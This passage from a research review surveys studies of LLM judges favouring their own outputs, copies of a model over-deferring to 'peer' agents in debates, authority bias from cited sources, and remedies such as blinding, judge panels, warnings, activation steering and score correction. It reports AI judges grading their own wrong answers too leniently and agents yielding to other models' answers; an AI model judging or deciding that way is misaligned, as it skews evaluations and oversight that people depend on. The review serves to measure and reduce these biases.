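Koyama and colleagues extended the question to models that read images. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 pictures, then scored their own and one another's captions. The researchers adjusted the scores for how lenient each judge was and how widely its scores varied, and then for each writer's average score. After these adjustments, all 12 models favoured their own captions. Some models in the LLaVA family also favoured each other's, possibly because they share components and training material. The adjusted scores measure how unusual a judge's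 opinion of a caption is, but not how many points the bias adds.

This family effect seems to conflict with the reanalysis of product descriptions, where five models all strongly preferred AI text but showed little or no extra preference for their own. Only two of those five, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were close relatives. Differences in what developers think a good answer contains may also show less in a one-paragraph sales pitch than in a detailed medical answer.

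### Recognition or familiarity

Researchers have proposed two main causes of self-preference. A model might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own, or it might favour any text that is predictable to it, as its own text usually is.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) first made the case that self-recognition helps explain why models favour their own answers, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summary from one by a person or another model 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a trained model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them.

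Models trained on unrelated skills, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship between recognising their own answers and preferring them. This suggests a stable connection but doesn't show which causes the other, and the researchers say the correlation alone doesn't prove their explanation. Training also made the models more confident in their choices overall, which could push both measures to extremes together.

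The researchers also swapped the authors' names on the summaries. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then each preferred whichever summary carried its own name. Llama 2 showed no clear change, and no model showed one on the other collection. The newer medical judges became slightly less biased when they saw the names, so being told who wrote an answer doesn't seem to drive their preference.

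Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the verdicts of language models with those of people. They found that the models favoured text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. They argued that self-preference is one result of a general preference for familiar, predictable text.

Awuni and colleagues found support for this across families. The perplexity of an answer's first 400 characters was about 2 for a judge from the same family and 4 for a judge from another. In their statistical model, an answer's odds of winning were 1.35 times as high when the judge came from the same family. Controlling for predictability reduced this to 1.12, a 61% drop in log-odds. Predictability may stand in for other things that models in the same family share, such as a preferred structure or the same factual beliefs, so the 61% doesn't measure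 the effect of predictability itself.

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges. If familiarity were the whole cause, a judge should treat its own outputs and other models' outputs alike when they are equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity alone can't explain the LiveCodeBench result unless predictability still varies a good deal within that quarter, which is possible. The less predictable quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

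The researchers asked each judge whether it had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. The figures were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval. The LiveCodeBench gap is large, but recognition may not be the cause, because a judge that wrongly considers some code correct may then be more willing to say that it wrote the code.

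Familiarity therefore has better support than recognition as a partial cause. It fits the preference for answers from related models, and it doesn't require a model to identify the author. Recognition may also contribute, but showing this would require an experiment that changes whether a model recognises a text without changing how predictable the text is.

### When a model can see its earlier answer

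In a conversation, a model can identify its earlier answer without recognising its own style, because the answer appears in its own turn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how much difference this makes. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. In a second turn, they gave it another language model's answer and accuracy, and invited it to change its own answer. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy.

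In half of the trials, the second prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half it replaced the answer with "xx". Unlike a person, who would remember the answer, Gemma has access to it only if the prompt contains it. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed the first answer, Gemma changed it in 85.0% of trials when it was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer.

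Seeing its own answer also made Gemma overconfident. When it could see the answer and had no advice, its confidence was 21 points higher than the evidence warranted. The same model had given that answer to the same question, so it added almost nothing Gemma couldn't work out again, but Gemma treated it as independent evidence.

When the researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. The rates were 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible. So Gemma wasn't just sticking to whatever answer was in the prompt. It wasn't blindly copying either, because in a simple task about even numbers it usually corrected a wrong answer the researchers had planted in its own turn.

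Gemma also gave too much weight to another model's disagreement. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. Suppose Gemma is 75% confident and a model with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds that Gemma is right should fall from 3:1 to 9:7, or about 56%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave its confidence at about 27%, and Gemma would switch.

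Gemma's over-reliance on advice was clearest when the adviser was right only half the time on two-option questions. Such advice is no better than chance and should change nothing, yet Gemma usually switched unless it was more than 77% confident. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. Gemma switched less often when it was shown its own answer, so its bias towards that answer partly offset its over-reliance on advice.

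GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from psychology and found that the models may judge options in ways that support their earlier choices. All these models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

### "Self" and "peer" in a debate

Some systems have several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied what happens in such a debate when an agent and its peer disagree. Conformity is how often the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. Their model of the debate splits the difference into two parts:

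conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight of peer − weight of self)] / total

An agent may switch because it already found the peer's answer more plausible, or because the prompt attributes that answer to a peer. To isolate the second part, the researchers repeated the debates without the words that identified each answer as the agent's own or a peer's. They call the resulting change in the difference the identity bias coefficient. A positive figure means that the labels favour the peer. These are the results, in percentage points, for medical exam questions and school mathematics:

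| Model | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | +58.4 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +40.8 | +22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +30.7 | +8.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | +20.0 | +7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.5 | −14.5 |

Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels shifted models towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions involved Mistral. When Qwen2.5 32B disagreed with the peer on medical questions, it adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time with labels and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, it did each about half the time.

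These results are consistent with the ones from Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues compared a visible answer with a hidden one, whereas Choi and colleagues always showed both answers and changed only the labels. A model can be more likely to keep an answer it can see and still defer too much to a peer who disagrees, as Gemma did.

The debates also give unusually clear evidence that agents over-weight answers labelled as a peer's. Every agent was a copy of the same model, so a peer's answer was no more likely to be right than the agent's own, and its style was no less familiar. Agents therefore had no reason to give the "peer" label extra weight. When the researchers removed the labels from Qwen2.5 32B's medical debates, agents switched from right answers to wrong ones 64.3% less often, but from wrong answers to right ones only 14.9% less often.

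## Separating self-preference from quality, uncertainty and labels

Researchers have tested three reasons a model judging answers might vote for its own: the answer is better, the model is guessing, or a label says the answer is its own. Strong models mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They still vote for their own worse answers fairly often, but they vote for other models' worse answers nearly as often. Labeling work "your own" raises most scores, regardless of who did the work. Some self-preference remains after these checks, and part of it may come from models writing and judging by the same standards.

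### When a model is right to prefer itself

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to measure how often a model's preference for its own answers was deserved. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. Each then judged its own answers against those of seven other models. The researchers called a model's vote for its own answer legitimate if that answer was better and harmful if it was worse.

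Models that did better on a task also judged answers to it more accurately and chose their own answers more often. Most of those choices were correct. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5 72B still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. The two mathematics figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong when its competitor was right. Suppose the model is right in 96 of 100 pairs where only one answer is right. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it chooses its own answer about 99.4 times, and nearly 97% of those choices are correct. The 86% figure matters more to a developer who wants a judge to catch mistakes.

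### Two errors in one figure

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from a simple measure of bias: how often a judge votes for its own answer, minus how often that answer should win. They split it into two parts:

bias = (1 − w) × u − w × (1 − v)

Here w is the share of comparisons that the judge's answer should win, and v is how often the judge votes for its own answer in those comparisons. The rate at which it votes for its own answer when that answer should lose is u, which the researchers call illegitimate self-preference. The first part of the formula measures how often the judge votes for its own answer when it shouldn't, and the second measures how often it fails to when it should.

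Suppose a judge's own output should win 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks it in 85% of those and 45% of the rest. The judge then wrongly picks its own output in 18% of all comparisons (0.4 × 0.45) and wrongly fails to pick it in 9% (0.6 × 0.15). The bias is the difference, 9 percentage points, so the judge picks its own output 69% of the time instead of 60%.

The two parts can also cancel out. If this judge voted for itself in only 70% of the comparisons it should win, its bias would be zero, even though it would still choose its own answer in 45% of the comparisons it should lose.

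In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), five models answered questions about long stories and articles and then judged the answers. DeepSeek-V3's answers should have won 66% of its comparisons with other models, but it voted for them 73% of the time, a bias of 0.07. The weaker models voted for their own answers less often than they should have. This may be because they were poor at recognising right answers, including their own, rather than because they were biased against their own answers.

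Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on u, but a high u doesn't prove self-preference either. A judge that picks between two answers at random has a u of 50%. Guessing is more likely in these comparisons because a model that got a question wrong will often have trouble judging answers to it.

### Swapping in another model's losing answer

Roytburg and colleagues measured how much of u comes from self-preference by replacing the judge's own answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same competitor. Suppose the judge in the example votes for the replacement 40% of the time. Neither answer in that comparison is its own, so self-preference accounts for only 5 of the original 45 percentage points.

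They applied this control to four earlier experiments. The mathematics, factual and programming questions came from Chen and colleagues, and the reading questions from Mahbub and Feng. The general requests, translations and truthfulness questions came from *Beyond the Surface*, and the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues. The table averages the published results over the judges that did each task.

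| Task | Votes for own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer | Judges' results still significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39% | +2.0 points | 2 of 11 |
| Factual questions | 49% | +6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| Programming | 33% | +4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| General requests | 38% | +6.6 | 5 of 8 |
| Translation | 32% | +4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Truthfulness | 35% | +11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Reading questions | 33% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
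| News summaries | 48% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that the control accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The published results produce that average only when the news summaries are excluded. Including them raises the control's share to about 93.5%.

Some judges evidently chose at random. On general requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model picked its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time.

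The judges differed widely, but the average does not show this because judges that voted more for the replacements offset judges that voted more for themselves. In the 28 results that stayed significant, about a quarter of the original self-preference remained. Larger models tended to keep more of it. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers to factual questions 23 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the difference was 19 points. Llama 3.2 3B did not favor its own wrong answers in mathematics, factual questions or programming.

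The control works best where an answer is either right or wrong, because two news summaries can lose to the same competitor by very different margins. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. If these models wrote better summaries, GPT-4 had good reason to vote for their summaries more often than for its own. The large negative figure for news summaries is therefore weak evidence against the original finding.

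Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of what the control removes to uncertainty. But a judge can also vote confidently for another model's wrong answer because the judge made the same mistake. In a further check, they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so that mainly the reasoning differed. Eight of 11 judges then showed no extra preference for their own version. The other three were large models. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 12 and Qwen2.5 72B by 8. A shared mistake can't explain those gaps, although the models might have found their own reasoning more convincing without recognising it as theirs.

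### Removing the writing

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models judged work that contained none of their own prose. Each model received a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and 30 times picked 20 as the most useful for a single story. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one.

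A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A judge could therefore have favoured selections that fit its own patterns, even with no wording to recognise.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. A statistical model that accounted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections estimated an average self-preference of 0.18 points. Excluding two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, reduced this to 0.003 points.

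They excluded these two judges because each had put at least 81% of its ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality. This clustering can look like self-preference. If a judge gives almost everything a 6 and other judges rate its selections as weak, the statistical model predicts lower scores for those selections than the judge gives them.

The exclusion changes the result so much that the researchers also analysed all ten judges together, letting the strength of self-preference vary between them. The average was again 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44, so it could easily be zero. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points. The researchers therefore found no self-preference common to the judges, though some may have favoured their own selections and others marked them down.

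### "Your own" and "another language model"

The researchers then tested the effect of labels on the same kind of work. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored similarly when blind. They showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

The first label raised scores by between 0.29 and 0.57 points, depending on the quality, and by 0.43 on average. The true author made almost no difference. Under the label "your own", judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 and other models' selections 4.91. The matching partly guarantees this result, so it isn't separate evidence that blind self-preference is absent.

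All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Both labels credit a language model, so a general preference for human or AI work can't explain the difference.

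The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, all rewritten by another model in a similar style. On a scale from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's "own" raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24. The label also lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, which simple favouritism wouldn't explain.

These results seem to conflict with the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, where revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. But a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies a judge's own work less clearly than "your own" does, since a model may not recognize its own name. The medical judges also had eight full answers to compare, while a list of 20 unconnected sentences offers little evidence of quality besides the label.

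The results differ more sharply in the debates that Choi and colleagues studied, where most models gave extra weight to an answer labelled as a peer's. A debating agent has to respond to a disagreement, whereas these judges scored one selection at a time. Labelling a text as the model's own may therefore help the text in one setting and hurt it in another.

### Whether guessing explains the medical rankings

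Guessing can also distort the measure behind the average bias of 1.22 places in the medical rankings. A judge that ranks eight answers at random puts each one at 4.5 on average. If the outside judges rank its answer seventh, guessing alone produces an apparent bias of +2.5, and if they rank it second, −2.5. For a judge that guesses on a share f of questions and otherwise agrees with the others:

bias from guessing = f × (average rank from outside judges − 4.5)

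Outside judges gave Qwen3.8-27B's answers an average rank of 7.0, so guessing on 13% of questions would explain its entire bias of +0.32. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers had an average rank of 3.7, so guessing would have made its bias negative, but its measured bias was +2.22.

If all eight judges guessed equally often, these effects would cancel. Even if the models with below-average answers guessed on every question and the others never did, the average bias would be about 0.6. Guessing therefore can't explain the full 1.22, although it may explain the results for the weakest models.

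### Favouritism or shared standards

A fixed-answer measure also can't separate favouritism from a difference in standards, however many questions it covers. A model that gives more weight to safety warnings than the other judges do will rank its own cautious answer higher than they do, but it would do the same for anyone's answer with similar warnings.

Only standards that differ between judges can have this effect. The medical judges generally ranked longer answers higher, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. If all eight shared this preference equally, it would raise a longer answer's rank by the same amount with its own model and with the outside judges, so it wouldn't count as bias. Ansari and colleagues accept that some of the measured bias may come from a shared style or a preference for certain kinds of evidence.

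The control used by Roytburg and colleagues can't yet isolate self-preference for these questions, because without doctors' verdicts nobody knows which answers should lose. The story selections don't isolate it either, because models chose sentences for their usefulness but scored the selections on other qualities, so they may have applied different standards to the two tasks.

Objective tests rule out one version of the explanation, because failing code is incorrect by any reasonable standard. When Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by difficulty, GPT-oss-120B's self-preference ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, so difficulty may explain much of its result there. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8 in all four groups, though the estimate for the easiest group was very uncertain. Repeated mistakes could still account for some of that self-preference.

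On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and comparatively weak self-preference on criteria about following instructions. Developers probably differ more over how a chatbot should talk to patients than over whether it followed an instruction, so judges may prefer their own answers because both reflect the same developer's standards. But the pattern also fits favouritism, since vague criteria leave a judge more room for it.

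Mahbub and Feng came closer to separating a judge's beliefs from its preference for its own writing. They had each judge reword its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, though it should have fallen if style were the main cause. When the answers didn't differ in style, the judges apparently chose the one they agreed with.

They then swapped the explanations, so that a judge saw its own wrong answer with the competitor's explanation, and the competitor's right answer with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the right answer, and the two weaker ones less likely. The stronger models may have favoured their own writing even when it supported a competitor's answer. They may also have written better explanations, which would be a good reason to choose them.

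A cleaner experiment would vary authorship and standards separately. Before seeing any answers, each model would list what a good answer to a medical question should contain. It would then write one answer to its own list and another to a different model's list. Doctors would check that answers written to the same list were equally accurate and complete, and every model would rank the answers blind. One possible set of results, with invented figures, shows how many places higher a judge ranks each answer than outside judges do:

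| Author | Judge's own list | Another model's list |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Another model | +1.0 | 0 |

Here the judge's standards account for 1.0 place and authorship for 0.2. If the two figures were swapped, authorship would account for most of the bias. A third model could rewrite all the answers in one style to separate the effect of authorship from that of familiar wording. The researchers could then add true and false labels to the same answers to measure how the labels affect the judging.

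The doctors would also need to say which lists describe good medical advice. A judge with poor standards gives its own answers too much weight, even if it would treat anyone else's the same way.

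## Correcting the bias

Developers can correct a biased model at several stages, from the text it reads to the score it gives. Most remedies reduce the bias they target, but several also make the model ignore reliable sources or reject its own answers when they are better. Some published tests can't detect that harm because they include only cases where the favoured source is wrong.

### Hiding the source or rating it

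The easiest remedy is to remove the source labels. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 biases of LLM judges, including a tendency to judge differently when they see well-known model names instead of aliases. A judge that sees only "Output (a)" and "Output (b)" can't respond to a name, but it can still respond to style because the wording stays the same. Recent models may recognise AI writing without a label.

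Hiding names also discards useful information. In the antibiotic example, when the journal and the chatbot disagree, a model that sides with the journal will be right 69% of the time. Without the names or any other evidence, it can only guess. Hiding names therefore suits a judge grading finished work better than a model choosing between conflicting documents.

When documents conflict, a developer can rate each source or claim for reliability. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReliableRAG* by adding a document with false information to each question's search results, which cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 49.9% to 19.3%. They then supplied credibility scores, either correct or estimated by a language model. Their own method, ReliableRAG, splits documents into short factual claims and selects those that score well on both relevance and credibility.

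| Method | Correct scores | Estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores used in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| ReliableRAG, first version | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, second version | 55.1% | 32.3% |

Correct scores undid nearly all of the damage or more than offset it, while estimated scores undid only part of it. Estimated scores depend on the scoring model's priors, a problem that ratings based on a source's track record avoid. Search systems can use such ratings too. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's search score by a reliability figure for its type of source.

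Even a correct rating helps only if the model uses it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark as separating two faults, misjudging a source's reliability and failing to act on a correct judgement. Better ratings can fix only the first. Several models that Zhang and colleagues tested had the second fault. They identified the better observer but did not act on the difference.

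### Changing the order and the wording

The order of answers still affects recent AI judges. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* that swapping two answers changed about 13% of verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders. Mahbub and Feng discard pairs on which the verdict changes, which probably removes many of the closest comparisons. Counting those pairs as ties keeps them in the results.

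To reduce the effect of style, Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. They then looked at questions that the judge had got wrong and its competitor had got right. Among four judges added to the original five, accuracy on these questions rose by 3 to 7 points. Mistral Small improved the most, from 26.8% to 33.5%. Thirty annotators compared 500 pairs and did not notice a difference in quality from the synonyms.

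The researchers attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. But Mistral Small picked out its own answer only 8% of the time before the change, so this is a poor explanation for its large gain. The synonyms may also have made the text less predictable to the judge.

When they included questions the judge had got right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3, which lost 2.8 points. Fuller rewording can also increase self-preference, as it did when the judges paraphrased their competitors' answers.

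### Using several judges

Mahbub and Feng also recommend barring each model from grading itself and taking a majority vote of several judges. If one of nine judges adds 0.3 points to its own answers, the panel's average for those answers rises by only 0.03, and barring that judge removes that increase. Judges should also be barred from grading other models from their own family, because they often favour them.

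If judges can't score their own answers, a different group of judges scores each answer. A judge that is lenient towards everyone then puts its own answers at a disadvantage, because it raises the scores of all the others. A developer can avoid this by using judges that have no answers in the contest, or by adjusting for each judge's severity.

A panel can't average out a preference that all its members share, such as the one for GPT-4's product descriptions. Shared mistakes limit panels too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

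effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, 18 judges would be worth 2.35, and adding more could never bring the total above 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and the best judge beat the panel on two other collections. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

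Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. A panel can still help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. On the main collection, the worst judge was wrong on 35.6% of items and the best on 28.2%.

### Warning the judge and asking it to reconsider

Clearer instructions don't reliably stop AI judges from favouring themselves. Self-preference persists when they use yes-or-no rubrics. Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported that step-by-step reasoning reduced it, but Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with other models' wrong answers as a control and got inconsistent results. Qwen models often favoured themselves more after reasoning, which may have happened because they repeated the reasoning that led to their wrong answers.

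Explicit warnings worked better against false signs of authority. Yin and colleagues gave three judges 500 pairs of answers. In each pair, the wrong answer cited invented studies, while the right one was casually worded and had no citations. One version of the prompt warned the judge about authority bias and told it to ignore references. In another, called self-debiasing, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for authority bias, and decided again. Neither method requires training. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

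| Judge | Standard prompt | Self-debiasing | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

The researchers also tested six other biases, such as preferences for long or confident answers. Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 results, one for each combination of judge and bias, by up to 15 points. Warnings made seven results slightly worse.

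Self-debiasing works less well than the warning against authority bias because the judge often defends its first verdict. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of these, and the warning corrected 62. On a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, the judge chose the answer that repeated his claim about vaccines. It then noted that the paper was fraudulent, but decided that its choice was unbiased because the answer was relevant. Telling Claude that the verdict came from another model changed accuracy by less than a point, so the pattern isn't explained by the verdict being its own.

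In this test, the answer with citations was always wrong. A judge that rejected every cited answer would score 100%, so a high score could come from better judgement or from a general distrust of citations. In tests by Khurana and colleagues, citations already made some models reject more true claims, and a warning could make that worse. The benchmark would need a second half in which the cited answers are right.

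The seven biases don't include self-preference, against which warnings have worked less well. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), reminding Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference corrected none of its biased votes. That model is much smaller and older than Claude Opus 4.6, so newer judges may respond better to warnings.

### Steering a model's activations

A developer with access to a model's activations can edit them while the model runs, which researchers call steering. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) first measured the problem by showing models a note in which a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. Seven of eight models then changed between 45% and 88% of their previously correct answers.

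To correct this, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations with and without the note, which gave them a direction. They then removed that direction from the activations, just as Huang and colleagues edited passage vectors. This reduced agreement with the wrong source by 65 to 80 percentage points in three model families. In Gemma 4, a similar direction had no reliable effect.

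The researchers also found a separate direction for agreement with a user who claimed expertise. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 69.6 points, while removing the user direction cut it by only 10.8. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave most of its deference to documents in place.

A related version of the method didn't measurably reduce accuracy on 300 general questions and 200 mathematics problems. But those questions didn't cite sources, so the test didn't measure whether the model still benefits from a correct source. Kumar and Chopra computed the direction for this version from both right and wrong endorsements, so removing that direction probably weakens the model's response to both.

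Barzdukas and colleagues measured this kind of harm for self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summary was better. The table shows how often each method changed Llama's vote.

| Method | Biased votes for itself | Correct votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged direction | 97% | 87% | 23% |
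| Steering, optimised direction | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Both directions in the table come from prompts that hid the authors. The best result for biased votes is misleading, because a direction that reverses 97% of biased self-votes and 87% of correct ones mostly just makes the judge vote against its own summaries. Suppose 20 of 100 votes are biased, 40 are correct votes for the judge's own summary and 40 are correct votes for the other. The averaged direction would reduce the number of correct votes from 80 to about 55, and the optimised one would reduce it to about 61. Preference training, which adjusts the model using examples of better and worse choices, would raise it to about 82.

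### Training on swapped labels

Training can also teach a model which of its outputs a source label should affect. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models factual claims with web evidence from sources labelled high-trust or low-trust. They wanted the evidence to determine the verdict, and the labels to affect only the model's confidence and whether it asked for more evidence.

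Swapping the trust labels nearly always changed confidence and requests for evidence as intended. But in the main test, Qwen3 8B also changed 10.5% of its confident verdicts. Ordinary fine-tuning for fact-checking raised this to 15.0%, although trust was not part of the reward. In the training data, the evidence refuted every claim that had a low-trust source, so the labels helped predict the right answer.

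Su and colleagues removed that clue by including each claim twice, with the original and swapped labels and the same correct verdict. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced changed verdicts by 7–35% in four of six tests without lowering accuracy. The improvement came from fewer switches to or from "not enough information", but reversals between "supports" and "refutes" didn't become less common. The method had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

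Putting the rule in the prompt made matters worse, raising the share of changed verdicts in the fine-tuned smaller model from 8.9% to 20.0%. This was mostly because the model declined to commit when its sources lost their high-trust labels. The prompt had also advised it not to commit if all its evidence was low-trust. The rule that Zhang and colleagues tried, however, helped some models, perhaps because it included instructions for weighing the sources.

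The rule that labels shouldn't change a verdict makes sense when the evidence can settle the claim. It doesn't suit the antibiotic question if the model has only two bare recommendations, because the sources' names are then the main evidence. Schuster and colleagues had a narrower aim, training a model to discount repetition but keep its ranking of sources.

### Subtracting a measured bias

Another approach is to adjust the judge's scores without changing the judge. Suppose a judge scores two answers 4.2 and 4.0. It wrote the first one and is known to add 0.3 points to its own work. Subtracting 0.3 lowers the first score to 3.9, so the second answer wins.

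Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate the bonus by comparing a judge's scores with people's. In simplified form, their model is:

judge's score = a + b × human score + g (only if the judge wrote the answer)

The constant a accounts for how lenient or severe the judge is, and b for how closely its scores follow human opinion. The remaining term, g, is the bonus the judge gives its own answers. The full statistical model also includes a bonus for answers from related models. Using human scores for 5,364 answers, the researchers found that g was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but negative for Llama 3 8B, so the correction would raise the scores Llama gives its own answers.

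The correction is too large if the estimate of bias includes a real difference in quality. Suppose the 0.3 in the first example is just the gap between the judge's average score for its own answers and its average for others' answers. If people using the same scale also rate the judge's answers 0.2 points higher, the bias is only 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 instead of 0.3 leaves the first answer ahead, 4.1 to 4.0, so it should still win.

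Unreliable human scores can cause a milder version of the same mistake. If they only partly capture how good the judge's answers are, g includes some of the judge's real lead. It can also include the judge's taste. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, and writes long ones, subtracting g would penalise its own long answers but not anyone else's.

A judge's uncertainty can also inflate an estimate of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that, in many cases, judges chose other models' losing answers nearly as often as their own, so subtracting the full rate at which they chose their own would remove far more than self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* subtracts the score that outside judges give the same answer, which removes deserved credit from the estimate to the extent that those judges are right. Even a correct average can be wrong for a single answer. If a judge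 adds 0.6 points to half its own answers and nothing to the rest, its average bonus is 0.3, but no answer received a bonus of that size.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a similar correction to pass rates, using the judge's error rates on a sample that people have checked:

true pass rate = (observed rate − r) / (s − r)

Here s is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and r is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If s is 0.9, r is 0.3 and the judge passes 66% of answers, the corrected rate is 60%. If the judge favors its own answers, the correction needs separate error rates for those answers. Suppose it passes half of its own wrong answers and still passes 90% of its own right ones. It will then pass 74% of its own answers when only 60% are right, and correcting with the general error rates would lower that figure only to 73%.

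### Checking a correction

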